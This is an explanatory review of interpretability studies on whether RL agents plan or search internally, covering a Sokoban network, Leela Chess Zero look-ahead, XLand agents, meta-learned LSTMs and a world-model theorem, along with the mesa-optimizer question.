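The account is most complete for how the network finds a route for a single box. It is much less complete for how boxes affect one another, which is much of the difficulty in Sokoban. The agent sometimes pushes one box part of the way, moves another, then returns to the first, apparently to save walking. Moving an obstacle or the agent by one square can also change which plan the agent follows. The researchers can't yet explain either behaviour.

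### Making plans reach further

The weights also help explain why the agent fails on zig-zag levels larger than 15×15 squares. Taufeeque and colleagues found that activations weaken as a plan gets longer, and that the plan can't extend beyond about 10 to 15 squares. The agent trained only on 10×10 boards, where plans rarely need to reach further.

They therefore multiplied the network's recurrent kernels, which update all channels, including the path channels, by a constant. With a factor of 1.2, the agent solved zig-zag levels of up to 25×25 squares and a 40×40 version of the dead-end level, which it had previously failed at 30×30. But with a factor of 1.4, it got stuck on the 40×40 level.

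A simple model shows why the factor has to be chosen carefully. Suppose each extension multiplies a route's activation by 0.8. After ten squares, about 11% is left. Scaling the kernels by 1.2 raises the multiplier to 0.96, which leaves about 66%. Scaling them by 1.4 raises it to 1.12, so the activation grows at every square. The real network limits how large activations can get, but its behaviour at 1.4 is similar. The plan gets stuck in a loop, and activations elsewhere change chaotically.

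This test is useful because it uses an explanation of a failure to repair that failure. It doesn't isolate the path channels, though, because the researchers scaled all the recurrent kernels. Scaling only the path channels' kernels worked less well, probably because the extension kernels need support from other parts of the network that the researchers haven't identified.

### Is it a search?

The team's 2024 post, *Pacing Outside the Box*, presented the agent as a clear-cut mesa-optimizer. A commenter objected that a mesa-optimizer, as Hubinger and colleagues define it, has to search internally, and asked whether the agent might instead use its extra thinking time to recognise more complex features of the board. In a later revision of the 2024 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded with low confidence that the agent does not search, because they had found no sign that it evaluated competing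 plans. But Bush and colleagues saw bidirectional search in the arrows decoded from their own agent.

In the June 2025 version, Taufeeque and colleagues sided with Bush and colleagues. Its title mentions "learned search" and a value function, and its abstract compares the agent's mechanisms to the components of classic bidirectional search. The ICLR version's title uses "planning" instead, and its abstract describes a "bidirectional planning-like algorithm" without mentioning a value function. In the slides for their ICLR talk, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues say they can identify "sort of a value function".

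The weights show that the agent uses extra time to extend routes and to abandon those that hit obstacles, which at least partly answers the commenter's question. Whether this counts as search depends on how strictly one applies the team's three-part definition.

| Requirement | What the network does | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Generates several plans | Holds two routes for the same box at once | Yes |
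| Evaluates their outcomes | Weakens routes that hit obstacles and favours those that reach a target | Partly |
| Selects the best | Lets the most active direction suppress the others | Yes, if activation counts as value |

The 2024 paper reported no evidence that the network represents several plans at the same time, so the level with two routes fills a gap. It is still doubtful that the network evaluates plans. It responds to whether a route works, but there is no evidence that it predicts how good the result would be.

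Breadth-first search shows why this may be enough. It extends every possible route from the start one square at a time and returns the first that reaches the goal. It never scores a route, but it is still considered a search algorithm. The Sokoban agent finds a route for one box in a similar way, although it extends routes from both ends and often drops a route before completing it. If breadth-first search counts as search, the agent's route-finding should too.

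The evidence supports a search for box routes, but not a search through solutions to the whole level. Possible directions for a box compete at individual squares, and Taufeeque and colleagues note that the network treats each box separately. They have not found two complete solutions for all four boxes competing with each other.

### The longer route wins

The claim that the agent has a learned value function is more doubtful. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the activations in path channels work like one, because the extension kernels spread them along a route and the agent follows the most active route. They also say that this value does not depend on the route's length, although the training reward penalises every step.

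Their evidence comes from a level with one box and two routes to its target, one 13 squares long and the other 7. Before the first move, the researchers wrote both routes into the network's memory, leaving out the last two squares of each. The network completed both routes and chose the longer one. The stronger linear kernels had extended the last part of the longer route, so it reached the target with higher activation. When the researchers left out three squares of the longer route and two of the shorter one, the network chose the shorter route.

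The choice therefore depends on which route connects first or, if both connect at the same time, which connects more strongly. In normal play, both routes start growing at the same time, so the shorter one usually connects first. The network can prefer short routes this way without measuring their length. Under the training reward, the longer route is worse because its six extra pushes add penalties and delay all later rewards.

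Breadth-first search would make the same mistake. It finds the shortest route because it starts all routes together. If someone gave it two partly finished routes, it would return the one with the fewest squares missing, even if that route was longer overall. That would show that it relies on timing to account for length, not that its objective ignores length. The same is true of the Sokoban agent. The experiment shows how the agent chooses a route, but is weak evidence that it learned a different objective from the one in training.

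Path length does affect the critic, whose estimate of future reward falls as the agent plans more steps. The researchers think the critic computes this estimate by counting active squares in the path channels. The agent therefore has a conventional value function that accounts for length, but this function doesn't seem to affect the competition between routes.

### Is it a mesa-optimizer?

The June 2025 version states that agentic mesa-optimizers exist and presents this network as one. The word "agentic" distinguishes the network from transformers in earlier work that seem to solve regression problems internally. The slides for the ICLR talk also call the network a "concrete example of a mesa-optimizer". This label is hard to reconcile with the more cautious language about search, since a mesa-optimizer searches by definition.

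Hubinger and colleagues also require an explicitly represented objective that the search uses to score its options. The path channels are a poor candidate because their activations represent the plan itself, along with everything that has strengthened or weakened it, and don't provide a separate standard for judging plans. The target channels are a better candidate because they mark where boxes should end up, and the network uses them to stop routes there. But they contain only locations, and the kernels that start and stop the routes encode the fact that boxes belong on them.

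*A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, an earlier post by researchers from the same organisation, describes the maze network that led to their Sokoban work. The network learned from 9×9 mazes with the correct path marked, and it could also solve a 33×33 maze. It appeared to fill in dead ends until only the path between two given points remained. The post calls the network "technically a learned optimizer" because it can connect any two points. This is a loose use of the term, since the network never compares one path with another and so wouldn't count as an optimizer under Hubinger and colleagues' definition.

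The Sokoban agent is a better candidate for a mesa-optimizer than the maze network because it represents competing routes and chooses between them. The label is reasonable if searching for box routes is enough and the objective can be partly implicit. The evidence does not meet a strict reading of the definition, because the researchers have only partly demonstrated the search and have not found an explicit objective.

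### A new route or a new goal?

None of these experiments changes the agent's goal. When the researchers made the agent choose the longer route, the box still ended up on the same target, and they had written in most of the route themselves. The edits to the box and agent channels also specify moves, and the agent then continues towards the real targets.

Some researchers consider retargeting infeasible in Sokoban because the game has no alternative goal. In Heist, an agent can go for a different key, and in Craftax it can gather a different material. In Sokoban, every reward apart from the step penalty comes from putting boxes on targets or keeping them there, so training gives the agent no reason to represent any other goal.

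That is a good reason not to expect a general-purpose goal in this network, but some experiments could still be useful. Target positions change from level to level, and the agent finds routes to them wherever they are. A researcher could erase a real target from the target channels, add one on an empty square, and see whether the agent pushes a box there. Taufeeque and colleagues don't report such a test. The test would probably require editing more than the target channels, because the picture enters every layer at every tick and would keep starting routes at the real target.

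If the edit worked, the agent would act as if there were a target in a new place, similar to moving the cheese signal in the maze agent. It would still be putting boxes on targets. A different goal would be something like keeping every box off the targets or pushing the boxes together in the middle of the board. There is no known way to set the kernels that start and stop routes at targets to produce either behavior.

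Even an edit limited to the target's location would show how much of the agent's skill depends on the real targets. Its route-finding should transfer easily, since the extension kernels work the same way wherever a target is, but its heuristics against getting boxes stuck might not. In the earlier probe experiments, the agent tended to resist pushing a box against a wall that had no target along it. If the new target were beside such a wall, those heuristics might stop the agent from delivering the box even after it had planned a suitable route.

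## Look-ahead in a larger network: Leela Chess Zero

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine whose neural network has about 109 million parameters, roughly 85 times as many as the Sokoban network that Taufeeque and colleagues trained. Interpretability researchers have examined whether this network looks ahead, meaning that it works out later moves before choosing the next one.

### A network that learned from a search

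The engine normally combines the network with Monte Carlo tree search, which tries out sequences of moves and uses the network to decide which ones to explore. The interpretability studies mainly examine the policy network without the search. They give it a position and read off a probability for each legal move, so any look-ahead must happen within a single pass through the network's 15 layers. The network is strong even without search. A bot that used only a slightly smaller Leela policy network reached ratings above 2600 on Lichess.

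Leela is a transformer that keeps a separate list of 768 numbers for each square of the board. The 24 attention heads in each layer move information between squares. The network scores a move using only the final numbers for the square the piece leaves and the square it reaches (its target square). Researchers can therefore look for information about a future move in the numbers for the squares involved in it.

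Leela's policy network is trained to imitate search, whereas the maze and Sokoban agents learned from reward and had no search to imitate. Leela's training games come from the engine playing against itself with search switched on, and the policy network learns to predict how often the search visited each move. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) says the network "only imitates the recorded search statistics".

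If Leela looks ahead, then a transformer can do some look-ahead in one forward pass, and training on search results can produce this ability. It would not follow that reward alone produces look-ahead, or that a larger maze agent would have it. Leela differs from the smaller agents in size, design, game and training, so no contrast between them can be clearly attributed to any one of these factors.

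### Moves that the network has not yet made

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) chose positions where look-ahead was especially likely. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning move and a known best line of play. They discarded a puzzle if a much weaker network, with 390,000 parameters, assigned more than 10% probability to any of the player's moves in that line. They also required that Leela assign at least 50% to each of those moves and that the opponent's reply be fairly obvious. Because of this selection, the results from the remaining 22,500 puzzles describe hard tactical positions that Leela solves, not its play in general.

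The researchers count each side's turn as one move, so the third move is the player's second. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn takes it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If Leela looks ahead, it should represent the rook's move to h4 before it moves the knight.

To test this, they used activation patching, the kind of swap that Mini and colleagues made between mazes. They altered one piece so that the winning move no longer worked but the weak network hardly noticed. They then ran Leela on the original puzzle with the activations for one square in one layer taken from the altered version. They measured the effect on the log odds of the correct move,

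ln(p / (1 − p))

where p is its probability. In layer 10, patching the third move's target square lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, which would reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Leaving aside the altered square and the first move's target, the most influential other square in each puzzle averaged only 0.55, which would reduce 50% to 37%.

In later layers, the first move's target square matters most, and one attention head seems to help carry the information there. Each head computes 4,096 values, one for every ordered pair of squares, which control how much information passes from one square to the other. Jenner and colleagues zeroed the one value in head 12 of layer 12 that lets information pass from the third move's target square to the first move's. This lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, a much larger effect than zeroing the head's other 4,095 values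 together.

Other heads connect squares that a knight, bishop or rook could move between. The researchers identified which piece makes the third move and stopped the heads for that piece from passing on information from its target square. In puzzles with more than three moves, this lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of cases, while blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect. The network therefore seems to use information about what the piece could do after it reaches that square.

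They also trained a probe to predict the third move's target square, given the first move. It was 92% accurate after layer 12, compared with 15% on a copy of the network with random weights. A probe on the weaker trained network would have been a stricter baseline, because it would show how well the third move can be predicted from a network that can't solve the puzzle.

These results depend heavily on sacrifices. In 83% of the selected puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the square the player just moved to, compared with 47% of the original puzzles. The effects were weaker in the remaining puzzles, where the single value in head 12 mattered less than the other 4,095 values. Jenner and colleagues also followed only one line of play per puzzle, so they did not test whether the network compares several lines.

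### Longer lines and rival lines

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) sorted puzzles by which moves share a target square. In a "112" puzzle, the first two moves go to the same square and the third goes elsewhere. In a "123" puzzle, all three go to different squares. Head 12 of layer 12 is the most important head in "112" puzzles, but patching any single head has little effect in "123" puzzles.

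The same dependence appears at the fifth move. Patching that move's target square has a strong effect in 11223 puzzles, where the opponent captures the piece that made the third move and the player then moves elsewhere. It has almost no effect in 11233 puzzles, where the fifth move lands on the square that the opponent has just moved to. Head 12 plays a larger part in lines that end in checkmate, while head 17 of the same layer plays a larger part in lines that don't.

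Cruz found information in the network about moves as far ahead as the seventh, which is the player's fourth. Probes located the seventh move's target square better than they did on a random network, but their accuracy was low, and Cruz thinks this move is near the limit of the network's look-ahead. Head 12 responds to similar patterns at the third, fifth and seventh moves. This suggests that the network uses one procedure at several depths rather than a separate one for each, and that the procedure is suited to certain kinds of tactics.

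Cruz also studied 609 puzzles in which Leela gave each of two first moves a probability of about one half. Patching the third move's target in one line often raised the probability of the other line's first move, so later moves in both lines seem to influence the decision. But the probabilities of all legal moves must add up to 1, so lowering the probability of one first move raises the other's even if the network processes the two lines independently.

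In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) found evidence of such parallel work in a later Leela network. They split its computation into simpler features and traced which ones supported each candidate move. The pathways for different moves were largely parallel. A network that scored several lines separately and played the best one would still be searching in Taufeeque and colleagues' sense, provided the scores reflected how each line turns out. The experiment with the piece-movement heads suggests that consequences have some influence on the network's choice. Cruz is more cautious, saying that the evidence can't definitively separate true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

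### Solutions that disappear in the last layers

Jenner and colleagues selected puzzles that Leela solves. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025, revised late 2026) looked at what happens when Leela fails in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*. They decoded the network's preferred moves after every layer by switching off the contributions of all later layers and passing the result through the normal output stage. In a tournament between the decoded players, the ratings were 609 for layer 0 (the first), 1,082 for layer 10, 1,670 for layer 13, and 2,268 for the complete network.

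Although play improves with layer depth, the complete network often misses a solution that an earlier layer favoured. In one puzzle, the queen can take on f1 with check and force mate on the next move, but the complete network ranks a quiet, losing queen move to c8 higher.

| Decoded after | Queen takes f1 | Queen to c8 |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 | 45.7% | 0.02% |
| Layer 10 | 59.3% | 0.04% |
| Layer 12 | 88.3% | 0.07% |
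| Layer 13 | 30.6% | 2.4% |
| Final layer | 5.8% | 37.0% |

Sandmann and colleagues call such cases forgotten puzzles. With filters similar to those of Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 of them, compared with 23,601 puzzles that the network solves. When they repeated the earlier experiments on the forgotten puzzles, the third move's target square still had an unusually large effect, and probes could find the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles.

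But an early layer can find the right move for a simpler reason than look-ahead, so 8,648 is not a count of how often the network overrides look-ahead. In the example, layer 0 gave the winning capture a 46% probability and gave nearly all the rest to three other queen captures. At that depth, the network probably just favours captures.

The researchers also compared the effect of patching the third move's target square with that of patching random squares. By this criterion, look-ahead was present in 85.9% of the 5,597 forgotten puzzles they could test this way. They then took 2,068 of these in which the correct move still ranked first at layer 13, and cut the link in head 12. The correct move lost first place in 29.9% of them. Cutting a similar link in layer 13 as well raised this to 44.4%, compared with 7.5% for cutting two other links. These figures are lower bounds, since the information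 can also travel by other paths.

### Overriding by caution

About 87% of the forgotten solutions involve a sacrifice, and most begin with a check or a capture, but in 68% of cases the network plays a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the network had learned a general preference for safe play, which is sensible in most positions but wrong in these.

To measure such preferences, they used scores for king safety, threats and other concepts from Stockfish 8, an older version of Stockfish. If c(s) is the score of position s, and s_m is the position after move m, then layer ℓ's preference for the concept is

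Δc_ℓ = Σ_m π_ℓ(m) [c(s_m) − c(s)]

where π_ℓ(m) is the probability that the layer gives to m. This is the average change in the score if the layer chose the moves. On ordinary game positions, the late layers increasingly favoured moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats, and gave less weight to attack.

To test causation, the researchers steered the network against this caution. They calculated which direction in activation space would make the network give less weight to reducing the opponent's threats, then pushed the activations that way after layer 13. This raised the share of puzzles solved from 88.6% to 92.4% on a general set of 10,000. Steering in random directions did much worse. The same setting, chosen without using the forgotten puzzles, recovered 71.7% of them.

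This is good evidence that caution contributes to the failures, but the steering does more than remove an override. With steering, the network also solved 34.4% of the puzzles in the general set that no layer had solved before. Puzzles tend to reward aggressive play, so steering towards aggression could help even where the network had no solution to override. The steering also made the network fail 129 puzzles it had previously solved.

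Lin and colleagues describe a related case in the later network. It assigned a probability of 28.8% to a queen move that gives immediate checkmate and 35.8% to a pawn capture. They traced the checkmate's lower probability to features that put too much weight on defending around one pawn.

The training objective does not seem to explain these failures, even though Leela learns to imitate a search rather than to solve puzzles. Sandmann and colleagues ran the search used in training on each forgotten puzzle, and its most visited move was the correct one in 99.4% of cases. Training on these positions would therefore have favored the solution. The positions probably never came up in training, and the network seems to have carried over a preference that works well in the games it learned from.

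The tournament ratings show that the last layer is still useful overall. When the researchers removed its influence on the choice of move, the network found the first move in 43.7% of the forgotten puzzles but in only 76.7% of those it normally solves. In the full engine, the search corrects most of the failures. It finds 53.7% of the forgotten first moves when limited to eight positions and 99.1% when limited to 2,048.

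### Influence without control

Look-ahead passes the usual causal tests even in forgotten puzzles. In the example with the queen on f1, cutting the link in head 12 lowers the winning move's probability from 5.8% to 1.0%, so look-ahead affects the output even though the network plays a different move. Showing that a planning mechanism influences the output therefore does not show that it governs behaviour. That requires measuring how often the final choice follows the plan, including when other influences in the network favour a different move.

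A wrong move also doesn't show that the network failed to find the right one. Similarly, the Sokoban agent's failures could come from bad plans or from good plans that it doesn't follow, even though editing its plan does change its moves. Comparing its decoded plans with its moves on the levels it fails could help to tell which.

A mechanism's importance may also change with the conditions. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) reports that circuits in a chess network moved to deeper layers as the skill level increased, although the weights stayed fixed. An edit that works at one skill level might therefore miss the relevant layers at another.

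A researcher could therefore give a planning process a new goal and still see little change in behavior, if later layers suppress the moves it produces. Something similar may have happened in the maze agent, which often ran to the top-right corner despite an edited cheese location. None of these chess studies tries to give Leela a different goal. Steering against caution makes Leela sacrifice pieces more readily, but the sacrifices it finds are still ways to win.

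## How far the findings carry over to agents meta-learned across many tasks

Leela is much larger than the maze and Sokoban agents, but it plays a single game with fixed rules on a board it can see in full. DeepMind's XLand agents act in three-dimensional worlds that they see in first person, and the goal and rules can change from task to task. In Hubinger and colleagues' toy model, such variety favours search, so a retargetable search is more likely to develop in these agents than in a maze agent trained only to find cheese. The evidence about their internals includes DeepMind's analysis of its 2021 agent, experiments on smaller agents that adapt using their memory, and a theorem about any agent that can pursue many goals.

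### Two XLand agents

Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, introduced XLand, a program that generates worlds of ramps and platforms and fills them with coloured cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs. It also generates goals from simple relations such as "hold a purple sphere" or "be near a yellow pyramid". A goal can offer several options, each requiring one or more relations to hold at once. If φ_ij is 1 when relation j of option i holds and 0 when it doesn't, the reward at each step is

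r = max_i min_j φ_ij

so the agent earns a point whenever at least one option is fully satisfied. With about 200 relations and three options of three relations each, there are more than 10¹⁸ different goals. The agent receives its goal and a first-person image, but not its reward. After five generations of training, it earned at least some reward in every test task that a person could solve.

This agent has a memory but gets only one attempt at each task. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), DeepMind's team gave its successor, the Adaptive Agent, one to six trials at each training task, each lasting 10 to 40 seconds. The agent kept its memory when the world reset between trials. The survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the underlying idea as slow learning in the weights over many tasks, combined with fast adaptation in the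 memory during a single task.

The team also added rules that change from task to task. For example, bringing a yellow sphere near a black cube might make both disappear and a purple cube appear. The agent often can't see these rules and has to discover them by trial and error. It typically tests different combinations of objects in early trials, then repeats the successful one faster in later trials.

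The single-player version has 353 million parameters, more than 270 times as many as Taufeeque and colleagues' Sokoban network. It is a transformer with a memory of about 1,800 steps, trained for 100 billion steps on a pool of 25 billion tasks. Extra trials improved its score on more than 80% of new tasks. On 30 tasks the team designed by hand, it improved with practice about as fast as human players. An ordinary recurrent network of similar size could not adapt this way.

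Unlike the maze and Sokoban agents, the Adaptive Agent learned with a model-based method. It was trained to predict its rewards, values and actions up to four steps ahead. Finding such predictions with a probe would therefore not be evidence that planning had emerged on its own.

### Inside the 2021 agent

By design, the 2021 agent has a separate module for its goal. An LSTM processes the images without access to the goal, and the goal module then uses the goal to pick out relevant information from the LSTM's state. For a goal with several options, this module estimates the value of each option. If an option's estimated value is higher than the current estimate for the whole goal, the module switches to that option's internal state.

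In one example, the agent could earn reward by putting a black pyramid on an orange floor or by putting it near a yellow sphere, among other options. At first it could see the floor but not the sphere, and its value for the whole goal stayed close to its value for the floor option. After about 2.5 seconds it saw the sphere. Its value for the sphere option jumped, and it carried the pyramid to the sphere instead.

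This is a comparison of alternatives, as the fourth test for retargetable search requires, but the alternatives are ways to satisfy the goal rather than plans for getting there. The comparison is also part of the network's design, though the trained agent doesn't follow it perfectly. The value of a whole goal should never be lower than the value of its best option, and this held about 90% of the time.

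Stooke and colleagues also changed the agent's goal during an episode, which never happened in training. On 500 test tasks with simple goals, they let the agent pursue one goal for 450 steps, then gave it another for the remaining 900. It scored almost exactly as well as an agent whose memory they wiped when the goal changed.

So this agent can pursue a new goal without losing competence, as the second and third tests require. But the researchers changed an input that the agent had always received, which is much easier than finding and changing a goal that training had created inside the network. The agent's design also helps explain the result. The LSTM never receives the goal, so its memory contains little about the old goal that could interfere with the new one, apart from traces such as the object the agent is carrying.

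To find out what the agent represents, the researchers recorded its activations over 30,000 episodes and fitted a Kohonen network to each of three parts of the agent. A Kohonen network is a sheet of reference points fitted to the data so that neighbouring points stand for similar activations. They coloured each point by how often a given fact was true when the agent's activations were closest to that point. They counted the fact as represented if they could tell from the colours whether it was true with a balanced accuracy of at least 80%, where guessing gives 50%.

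By this standard, the LSTM represents how much of the episode has passed, whether the agent is holding something, and whether it is currently earning reward, although the agent never receives the reward as an input. The agent does not seem to track all the relations in its goal, including those in options it isn't pursuing. Stooke and colleagues conclude that it has a good but focused understanding of its surroundings.

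The result about reward is less surprising because training explicitly taught the network to predict whether the relations in its goal hold. The analysis also lacks a baseline like those in the Sokoban studies, so it doesn't show how much of this information a probe could have read from the image. None of the facts concerns a future action. A researcher could run a causal test fairly easily with this design by raising the value of an option the agent rarely chooses and checking whether the agent then pursues it.

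The main experiments on the Adaptive Agent compare its scores across different network sizes, memory lengths and sets of training tasks. They provide good evidence that the agent adapts, but little evidence about the internal states that make adaptation possible.

### Memory as a record of beliefs

Much simpler meta-learned agents give an idea of what such a memory might contain. In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) trained LSTM networks on 14 kinds of task with a known optimal strategy. In ten of them, the network predicts the next observation, such as the next toss of a biased coin. The other four are two-armed bandits, in which it chooses repeatedly between two slot machines with unknown payouts. Each episode lasts 20 steps and has new odds, so the network has to learn them during the episode.

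A Bayes-optimal agent starts with the correct probabilities for each possible set of odds and updates them with every observation. For machines that either pay or don't, it only has to remember the number of wins w and losses l on each. If all payout rates are equally likely at the start, its estimate of a machine's rate is

(w + 1)/(w + l + 2)

One win and no losses gives an estimated win probability of 2/3, and so do three wins and one loss. The agent still needs both counts, because the machine it has tried less is more worth exploring.

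The trained networks behaved almost exactly like Bayes-optimal agents. To compare their internal states, the researchers trained a small network to translate one agent's memory state into the other's after the same observations. They then checked whether the translated state led to the same output. Translating the LSTM's state into the optimal agent's state produced little error in the states or the outputs, but the reverse translation sometimes gave the wrong outputs.

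Mikulik and colleagues think the LSTM stores more information than it needs. An optimal agent reaches the same state after heads-tails-heads as after tails-heads-heads, because the two sequences are equivalent evidence. The LSTM may reach a different state for each, in which case the optimal agent's state does not determine the LSTM's. A researcher may therefore be able to read the agent's belief accurately and still not know how to write a new belief into its memory in a form that the network will use properly.

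The experiment also shows why state comparisons need controls. On the bandit tasks, the researchers could translate even untrained networks' states fairly well. A large random network tends to have a different state for every history, so a flexible translator can recover the counts from those states.

These results concern beliefs rather than goals, because the odds changed from task to task but the objective stayed the same. Bayes-optimal play also doesn't require search at the moment of choosing. For the bandits, the researchers computed a score for every possible pair of counts in advance, and the optimal agent picks the machine with the higher score. *What is Going on Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?* (2021) describes a similar arrangement, in which the LSTM estimates the state of the world and a policy layer acts on that estimate. If the Adaptive Agent works like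 this on a larger scale, its memory would contain beliefs about hidden rules, but its choices could still come from habits rather than search.

### Foraging with a 9×11 view

Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, studied agents in ForageWorld, a modified version of Craftax that sits between Craftax and the XLand worlds. The agent sees only the 9×11 squares around it, about 1% of a generated 96×96 arena. It has to find cows and water, sleep, and avoid predators. The cows in an area run out for a while after the agent eats there, so it has to move on and return later. The reward depends on keeping health, food, drink and energy above half of their maximum, not on eating as much as possible.

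The main agent was model-free, with a recurrent memory of 512 units. In a new arena, it first explored in widening loops around its starting point, then went back to places where it had found food, often by a direct route. Its weights were frozen in these tests, so it must have learned the layout within its memory. A network without memory did much worse.

The researchers then modelled which feeding place the agent would choose, using its situation 50 steps before it ate. The agent preferred places where it had eaten less often and tended to avoid those where it had met more predators. These choices depend on the agent's own history in that arena, which makes them better evidence of memory-guided decisions than anything in Procgen Maze. However, a habit of heading towards the remembered place with the strongest positive association could also produce them, without any planning for what happens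 on the way.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues looked for plans inside the network by training linear decoders to predict the agent's position at various past and future times from its 512 memory activations. They trained the decoders on the first 75% of each episode, tested them on the rest, and compared the errors with those of a baseline that used average displacements.

A decoder can predict an agent's future positions even if the agent has no plan. If an agent usually keeps walking in the same direction, its position several steps ahead can be predicted from a memory that contains only its current direction. Some of the foraging agents were also trained to report their own position, so their good map of their location was partly a result of that training. Removing this extra training made agents perform worse in large arenas but not in small ones, which suggests that knowing their position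 helps them travel far.

The study uses decoding, statistical models of the agent's choices, and comparisons between differently built networks. These methods don't show what the agent would do if someone changed the food location stored in its memory. That experiment would be the closest equivalent to moving the cheese signal in the maze agent, except that the target could be out of sight.

### A world model in every general agent

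*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, an agent can't become competent at many goals without an internal model of its world. The environment must have a finite number of situations, all visible to the agent, and rules that don't change over time. The agent must be able to get from any situation to any other. It receives a goal as an input and always chooses the same action given the same history and goal.

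The goals are sequences of up to n subgoals, such as reaching one place and then another, or a choice between several such sequences. For every goal of this kind, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. By a world model, the researchers mean a set of estimates P̂ of the true probabilities P that an action in one situation leads to another. They show that anyone who can give the agent goals and watch its choices can recover such estimates with an error of at most

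√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.11 for goals with 51 subgoals and 0.03 for goals with 501.

The proof uses bets to infer what an agent "knows" about its environment. Suppose a robot's step on ice succeeds with probability 0.8, and an observer wants to find this number from the robot's choices alone. The observer sets a goal that the robot can meet in two ways. It can turn left and then try the step 50 times with at most k successes, or turn right and try it 50 times with more than k successes. A competent robot turns right when k is small and switches to the left when k is around 40. The observer sees this switch in the robot's first move and estimates the probability as 40/50, or 0.8.

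In an experiment with 20 situations and 5 actions, this kind of questioning recovered a fairly accurate model even from agents that failed completely at some goals, because the model's accuracy depended on the agents' average performance. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action needs no world model.

The theorem's assumptions exclude most of the agents that interpretability researchers have studied. The maze mouse and the Sokoban agent can't receive different goals, so nobody can offer them such bets. Sokoban also breaks the rule that every situation must be reachable from every other, because a box pushed into a corner stays there. XLand agents do receive goals, but they see only part of the world, and their goals don't specify long sequences. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*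 (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to partly visible environments and to agents that choose partly at random, though for random choices the proof requires δ to be below one half. The extended theorem still requires competence at long, precisely specified goals, which nobody has shown for the XLand agents.

Even where the theorem applies, a world model doesn't by itself identify the agent's goal, because it describes what would happen after each action and is the same whichever outcome the agent is pursuing. In the theorem, the goal is supplied from outside and the observer already knows it. Someone worried about goal misgeneralization can see the agent's choices but doesn't know what it is trying to achieve. Having a world model helps with inferring the goal, but Richens and colleagues note that inferring a reward fully also requires knowing the agent's best behaviour in several environments.

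An agent can also have a world model without searching over plans. For example, an agent could look up its actions in an enormous table that lists the best action for every history and every goal. It would satisfy all the assumptions, and an observer could recover the probabilities from its choices, but it would never predict anything or compare two plans. Real networks are far too small to store such a table, which makes it more plausible that they compute with some kind of model, but the theorem doesn't depend on this limit on space. Richens and colleagues say they prove that the policy contains a world model, not that the agent uses it for planning.

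### What changes between the small agents and these

The most successful edits in the small agents, from the cheese channels to the Sokoban path channels, relied on activations whose positions match squares on the board. The Adaptive Agent combines its image, goal, rules, last action and last reward into a single list of numbers at each time step before passing it to the memory. A researcher can't look at such a list and see which square is active, or set the activation for one square to +5.5. This affects probes less, because a researcher can give a probe a location as an extra input and have it predict what is there.

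*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* used this method on GPT-OSS-20B, a language model that read grid mazes as text and chose one move at a time. A small nonlinear probe identified the contents of a square with 69% to 75% accuracy, depending on grid size, compared with 20% to 39% for a linear probe. The decoded maps were blurred, but usually placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their real positions. Another probe predicted the next move correctly in 66% of cases after the model had reasoned about the maze, and all of the next five moves in 7% of cases before it had reasoned. Random guessing would get five moves right only 0.1% of the time, but this is a weak baseline because the maze's shape makes some sequences much more likely than others. Of the moves that were wrong in the real maze, 58% on average were right according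 to the decoded map, so some errors may come from a poor map rather than a failure to pursue the goal. However, the decoded map predicted the model's moves slightly less well overall than the real maze did. The causal evidence is weakest, because replacing activations changed the model's choices only when the researchers did it in all layers at once.

A fair baseline is harder to build when the agent can't see the whole level. In Sokoban, a probe on the board is a fair comparison because the board contains everything the agent could know. In XLand, a probe on the current image would be too easy to beat, since the agent also remembers what it saw earlier, so a fair baseline would need the whole history of images. The Sokoban agent's method of building routes also may not carry over, because it starts from both the box and the target, and an XLand agent may not have seen its target yet.

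Training on one fixed goal mainly limits how far the negative findings carry over. The Sokoban agent did not need a replaceable goal, whereas an XLand agent, with 10¹⁸ possible goals, would benefit from keeping its goal separate from its skills. The lack of a replaceable goal in the Sokoban agent is therefore poor evidence about XLand agents.

Supplying the goal as an input makes some experiments easier. A researcher can make a steering vector for the goal by changing only the instruction and keeping the world the same, whereas in the maze, changing the target always changed the image too. But a probe for the goal becomes almost meaningless, because it could succeed just by decoding the instruction. The agent might represent the instruction perfectly and still pursue something else. If purple spheres had always been at the top of a ramp in training, the agent might treat "hold the purple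 sphere" as "climb the ramp". To detect this, researchers would still have to test the agent with the sphere away from the top of the ramp, as Langosco and colleagues did with the cheese and the corner.

The analysis of weights may not carry over to tasks with hidden rules. The Sokoban network's extension kernels contain the rules for pushing boxes, which are the same in every level. The Adaptive Agent has to discover the rules of a new task and store them in its memory, so its weights could at most contain a general procedure for learning and using rules. Hidden rules also make the labels for plan probes less reliable, because in Sokoban those labels came from the agent's later moves. If an agent is about to test whether two objects combine, its later moves depend on the result, so a probe could decode its current plan perfectly and still predict those moves badly.

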